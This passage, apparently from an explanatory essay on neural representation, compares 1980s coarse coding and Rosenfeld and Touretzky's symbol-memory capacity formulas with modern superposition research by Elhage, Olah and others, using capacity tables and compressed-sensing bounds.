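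| A feature | A point in a space of d dimensions | An arbitrary symbol | One number in a list, with its own importance |
| Its representation | The units whose fields contain the point | A set of units | A direction in N dimensions |
| How features combine | Logical OR: a unit is on if any point lies in its field | Logical OR: a unit is on if it belongs to any stored pattern | Weighted sum of directions |
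| Reading | Weighted sum of the active units | Check that a whole pattern is on | Weighted sum, bias and ReLU |
| Source of the code | Design | Design | Training |
| Measure of error | Accuracy for one point, resolution for several | Probability of at least one ghost | Average squared error, weighted by importance |
| Role of density | Limits the width of the fields | Sets the number of units needed, through K | Determines whether sharing a dimension lowers the loss |

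### Merging features or adding them

The rule for combining features determines which errors can occur. In the earlier six-unit memory, W used units 1, 2 and 3, X used 3, 4 and 5, and Y used 2, 3 and 4. Storing Y after W and X changed nothing because those units were already on. If each unit instead added the contributions from the stored symbols, W and X would produce activities of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, while all three symbols would produce 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

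A sum can therefore preserve information that a logical OR destroys, but a simple readout may not recover it. With only W and X present, adding up the activity of each pattern's units gives 4 each for W and X, but also 4 for Y, which is absent. In the symbol memory, the state of the units is itself ambiguous, whereas interference in the toy model often reflects the weakness of the readout.

Sums also allow negative contributions, so features can cancel, as two equally strong features in an antipodal pair do. This cannot happen in a symbol memory, where a stored symbol appears present whatever else the memory holds.

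### The formula they share

Rosenfeld and Touretzky limited P, the probability that even one ghost appears among all F symbols. Many uses could tolerate a few ghosts, as long as their number stays below a small fraction ε of the K symbols actually present. With this looser limit, the 1988 formula takes the same form as the compressed-sensing bound that Elhage and colleagues applied to their toy network, although neither paper makes the comparison.

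With the best random patterns, an absent symbol is a ghost with a probability of about e^(−N/(eK)). Nearly all F symbols are absent, so the memory has about F · e^(−N/(eK)) ghosts on average. Setting this number equal to εK and solving for N gives

N = e · K · ln(F/(εK)) = e · K · [ln(F/K) + ln(1/ε)].

The compressed-sensing bound requires the number of units, N, to be at least of the order of K · log(F/K), where F is the number of features and K is the number active at once. For a fixed error tolerance ε and sparse features, this differs from the earlier coarse-coding expression only by a constant factor. In a memory with 2,000 units and an alphabet of 15,625 symbols, allowing ten ghosts (symbols that appear to be stored but are not) raises the capacity from 51 symbols to about 100.

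At a fixed density, K is proportional to F, so the number of symbols is proportional to the number of units. Elhage and colleagues reached the same conclusion about features. If up to a tenth of K ghosts are allowed, random patterns hold about 0.8, 5 and 40 symbols per unit at densities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The compressed-sensing formula, without its unknown constant, gives 4, 22 and 145.

However, the 1988 formula gives a number of units that is enough for random patterns and a simple check to work, while the compressed-sensing bound gives a minimum number of dimensions. Below that minimum, no method that meets the bound's conditions can recover every list with K nonzero entries. The bound also covers graded values and every possible list, whereas the formula covers on-off symbols and an average over random sets.

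The formulas share a form because specifying which K of F items are present takes roughly K · log₂(F/K) bits when K is much smaller than F, so any code whose units have limited precision needs room for that many bits. Rosenfeld and Touretzky found similar formulas for their own four schemes and called the similarity unsurprising, though "aesthetically pleasing". The match with compressed sensing is therefore good evidence that the 1988 paper contained the right tradeoff for on-off symbols. It is weaker evidence of a special connection between symbol memories and neural networks, since most efficient schemes would match too.

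### Positions grow slowly, patterns grow exponentially

The 1986 coarse code follows a different formula. A dot's position determines which fields contain it, so the units can distinguish as many positions as there are regions into which the fields divide the space. N circles divide a plane into at most N² − N + 2 regions. In d dimensions, the maximum for N balls grows only as N^d.

The table compares circles with random patterns that can hold 20 symbols at once with a ghost probability of 0.01.

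| Units | Positions that circles can distinguish, at most | Symbols that random patterns can represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 million | about 730,000 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 million | about 54 trillion |
| 4,000 | 16 million | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Doubling the number of units quadruples the number of positions that circles in a plane can distinguish, but roughly squares the number of symbols, even though the circles have the easier task of registering only one dot. In six dimensions, where balls replace the circles, doubling the number of balls multiplies the number of positions by about 64, which is still far less than squaring it.

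The difference arises because geometry rules out most combinations of units in the coarse code. Units whose fields do not overlap can never respond to the same dot, and crossing a field boundary changes only one unit. The symbol memory's random patterns have no such restriction, and they overlap very little. Treated as directions, two patterns of 28 units out of 2,000 are typically about 89 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues likewise explain the room for superposition by the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In this respect, the symbol memory is much closer to modern work than the better-known coarse code is.

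### Which features share units

In a coarse code, nearby dots share most of their units by design, because they usually need to have similar effects. Rosenfeld and Touretzky encoded unrelated symbols, so they considered similar patterns undesirable.

In superposition, unrelated features share dimensions, and the toy networks tended to assign perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together. A coarse code can instead give the greatest overlap to the features most likely to occur together. For example, pieces of the same edge in an image usually appear together, and their codes overlap heavily because they lie close together.

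The two principles are compatible when only one value can occur at a time. For example, in the character count that Gurnee and colleagues found in a language model, neighbouring counts have similar representations, but they never interfere with each other because a line has only one count at any point.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky came close to the modern principle when they observed that a designer who knew two symbols would never be in memory together could assign both to the same pool of units. In modern networks, training finds such pairs, so a designer does not have to specify them.

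### Composition against superposition

In an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Chris Olah (2023), a co-author of the toy-models paper, argued that people use the term "distributed representation" for two strategies. Composition represents an object by combining independent features, such as its colour and its shape. Superposition represents more features than there are neurons. His examples come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, who described four codes for the 16 possible combinations of four colours and four shapes.

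| Thorpe's code | Neurons for 16 objects | Strategy in Olah's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | Neither |
| Semi-local | 8 | Composition |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Both |
| Highly distributed | 4 | Superposition |

The local code has a neuron for each object, such as a red circle. The semi-local code has a neuron for each colour and each shape, so a red circle turns on "red" and "circle". What a network learns about red things then also applies to new red shapes. The highly distributed code gives each object an arbitrary pattern over four neurons, which have 16 states. The semi-distributed code combines these strategies. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

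Olah pointed out that these codes differ in how useful they are to the next layer, as well as in how distributed they are. A single unit that reads the local code can respond to any of the 65,536 possible sets of objects. A unit that reads the four neurons of the highly distributed code can respond to only 1,882 of them, and it often cannot pick out something as simple as "red". The semi-local code makes "red" easy to read, but a unit that reads it cannot respond to black circles and white triangles without also responding to black triangles or white circles. The X and Y groups had the same problem with two chosen dots.

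Olah's central claim is that composition and superposition compete for the same states. N two-state units have 2ᴺ states. If F features can occur in any combination, they need 2ꟳ states, so F cannot exceed N. If only one feature can occur at a time, F can be almost 2ᴺ. Counting states also gives the limits between these two cases, shown here for 20 units.

| Most features present at once | Most features that 20 units can represent |
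|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,447 |
| 3 | 184 |
| 5 | 42 |
| No limit | 20 |

These are upper limits for any code, and a code that is easy to read would fall well below them. They show how quickly the room for extra features disappears as more features can occur together. Olah regarded this as the same tradeoff the toy models explore by varying sparsity.

Olah made no claim of novelty and asked readers for earlier work. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already complained that "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly, and *Distributed vs. local representation* separates several meanings of "distributed", including the case where one pattern represents many items. Rosenfeld and Touretzky came closer to Olah's point in 1988. They distinguished codes in which each unit stands for a feature, so that generalization emerges automatically, from codes in which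 only the whole pattern has a meaning. They also noted that adding structure to a symbol memory gives up some capacity but can bring useful generalization. They lacked a general account of why capacity and generalization compete.

### Two benefits in the 1986 chapter

The 1986 chapter is a good test of Olah's distinction because Hinton and colleagues claim that distributed representations have both benefits, automatic generalization and efficient use of units, and support the two claims with different examples.

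"Distributed Representations" illustrates generalization with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions and then raises its estimate that gorillas like onions. This works because each ape's pattern has a part common to all apes and a part specific to its species. Suppose each pattern has ten active units, six of them common, and learning adds 0.1 to the connection from each active unit. The total input to "likes onions" rises by 1 for chimpanzees and by 0.6 for gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the common units, and the preference becomes specific to chimpanzees.

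In Olah's terms this is composition, and the example avoids superposing separate items. Hinton and colleagues note that it would be hard to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time in one group of units, so they use separate groups for the animal and the food, and each group holds only one item.

Hinton and colleagues used their word-set model to argue that distributed representations can be efficient for arbitrary meanings, where generalization would be harmful. They wrote that the effects of overlap count as interference when the items are unrelated, and that perpendicular patterns would prevent interference but also eliminate generalization. They had therefore described the tension in 1986, but they did not calculate how much capacity each benefit requires.

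Coarse coding of positions is a harder case for Olah's distinction, because the same overlap both gives nearby dots similar effects and lets the code use fewer units than a local grid of equal accuracy. What the network learns about a dot spreads only to nearby positions, whereas with separate X and Y groups it would spread along the whole row and column. Olah's claim was about generalization between distant cases, so coarse coding does not refute it, but his two categories don't describe codes for continuous quantities very well.

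### The question of credit

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was not a novel idea, and named compressed sensing and the distributed, dense and population codes of neuroscience as closely related ideas. They also described the two meanings of "distributed" that Olah later developed. The 57 references in the original September 2022 paper include Thorpe's 1989 paper, a 2003 article by Plate on distributed representations and a 2013 review of representation learning by Bengio and colleagues, but not the 1986 chapter or the 1988 paper.

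A later version identifies the earliest known reference to superposition in artificial networks as work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a combination of the embeddings for each meaning. The idea also came from the discovery of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The later version also credits readers with pointing out further connections to earlier research.

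Elhage and colleagues treated the probability that features occur together as a central concept, and they saw this as a notable difference from the neuroscience they had encountered. That was fair to what they had read, but the PDP literature also treated co-occurrence as central. Hinton made sparse features a condition of coarse coding in 1981, and K, the number of symbols stored at once, appears in every capacity formula that Rosenfeld and Touretzky derived. The modern work added a probability for each feature and experiments with correlated features.

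The later work seems to have rediscovered the earlier ideas more than inherited them. Elhage and colleagues describe a line of ideas that runs through word embeddings and polysemantic neurons, not coarse coding. The reference list can't rule out indirect influence, because the ideas of the 1980s had become part of the field's general background.

Several recent papers stress continuity with the earlier work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies superposition as a type of distributed representation. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) for the idea that patterns across many units encode complex concepts, and describes superposition as what happens when there are more features than units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) starts with a human neuron that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. It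 explains similar behaviour in artificial networks using compressed sensing and frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that outnumber their dimensions.

These papers show that the earlier and modern work are similar, but the 1988 formula is a stronger argument for continuity because it relates the number of units, the number of possible symbols and the number present at once. The modern theories that most resemble it describe computation with on-off features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two of them. Hänni and colleagues' networks alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, and N units can imitate a circuit with on the order of N^1.5 units, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's networks apply a threshold after each stage and can imitate a circuit with nearly N² units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's reading rule is also a threshold, but their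 memory only stores symbols and leaves all computation to the rest of the network.

### What was new in 2022

The argument that superposition breaks with the earlier work starts from what counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder of a given type can recover each one to within a stated error. They measure the degree of superposition by the number of recoverable features per dimension. If the features are the two coordinates of a dot on a plane, a coarse code with 1,000 units has 0.002 features per dimension, which is the opposite of superposition.

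If each distinguishable region counts as a feature instead, the network with fields of radius 0.05 has about 31 features per unit. A threshold unit can recognize any one region by taking positive input from the units that are on there and negative input from all the others. This description also passes the test, but only if there is one dot. Whether the 1986 code is an example of superposition therefore depends on what the rest of the network must read from it.

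The toy models also changed the alternative to sharing. In the 1980s, every feature had to be represented, and sharing was a way to save units. The 2022 models had a fixed number of dimensions, so the alternative was to leave a feature out. This difference largely explains why the thresholds are so far apart. Random patterns with a strict limit on ghosts save units only below a density of about 3 per cent, whereas sharing a dimension between two equally important features is better than leaving one out at any density below about 57 per cent. The difference also reconciles the toy models with Hinton and colleagues' warning that coarse coding can only do harm when half the features are present, because they were comparing it with a local code that had a unit for every feature.

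When a network can leave features out, their relative importance matters. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's P gives every ghost equal weight, even a ghost of a rare, trivial symbol. Neither the 1986 accuracy formula nor the 1988 capacity formulas can predict the toy networks' mixture of dedicated dimensions, shared dimensions and omitted features.

Learning was only partly new. The word network of 1986 had already learned its code, although it had as many word-set units as words. Rosenfeld and Touretzky proposed a procedure that starts with patterns of equal size and reduces their overlap by shuffling symbols between randomly chosen units. Training a toy network also reduces overlap, but it trades off the interference that overlap causes against the benefit of representing another feature, using examples of which features occur. Elhage and colleagues could therefore show that ordinary training produces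 superposition when the conditions favour it, which could not be established by analysing a designed code.

The sharp transitions have no real counterpart in the earlier work. In a symbol memory, ghosts become more likely as K rises, and the best pattern size shrinks gradually, whereas the toy networks can switch abruptly between arrangements. However, McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurred area in the phase diagram. Elhage and colleagues saw a closer parallel in compressed sensing, where recovery of a whole list changes from almost certain success to almost certain failure, but they did not know whether the two kinds of transition were connected.

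Because training chooses the directions, researchers must also discover what the features are, which the designers of the 1980s did not have to do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits the toy models with leading to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activity down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In an early test described in a comment on the toy-models paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the research company Conjecture mixed known artificial features and recovered them almost exactly with such a network. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Methods have improved, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.
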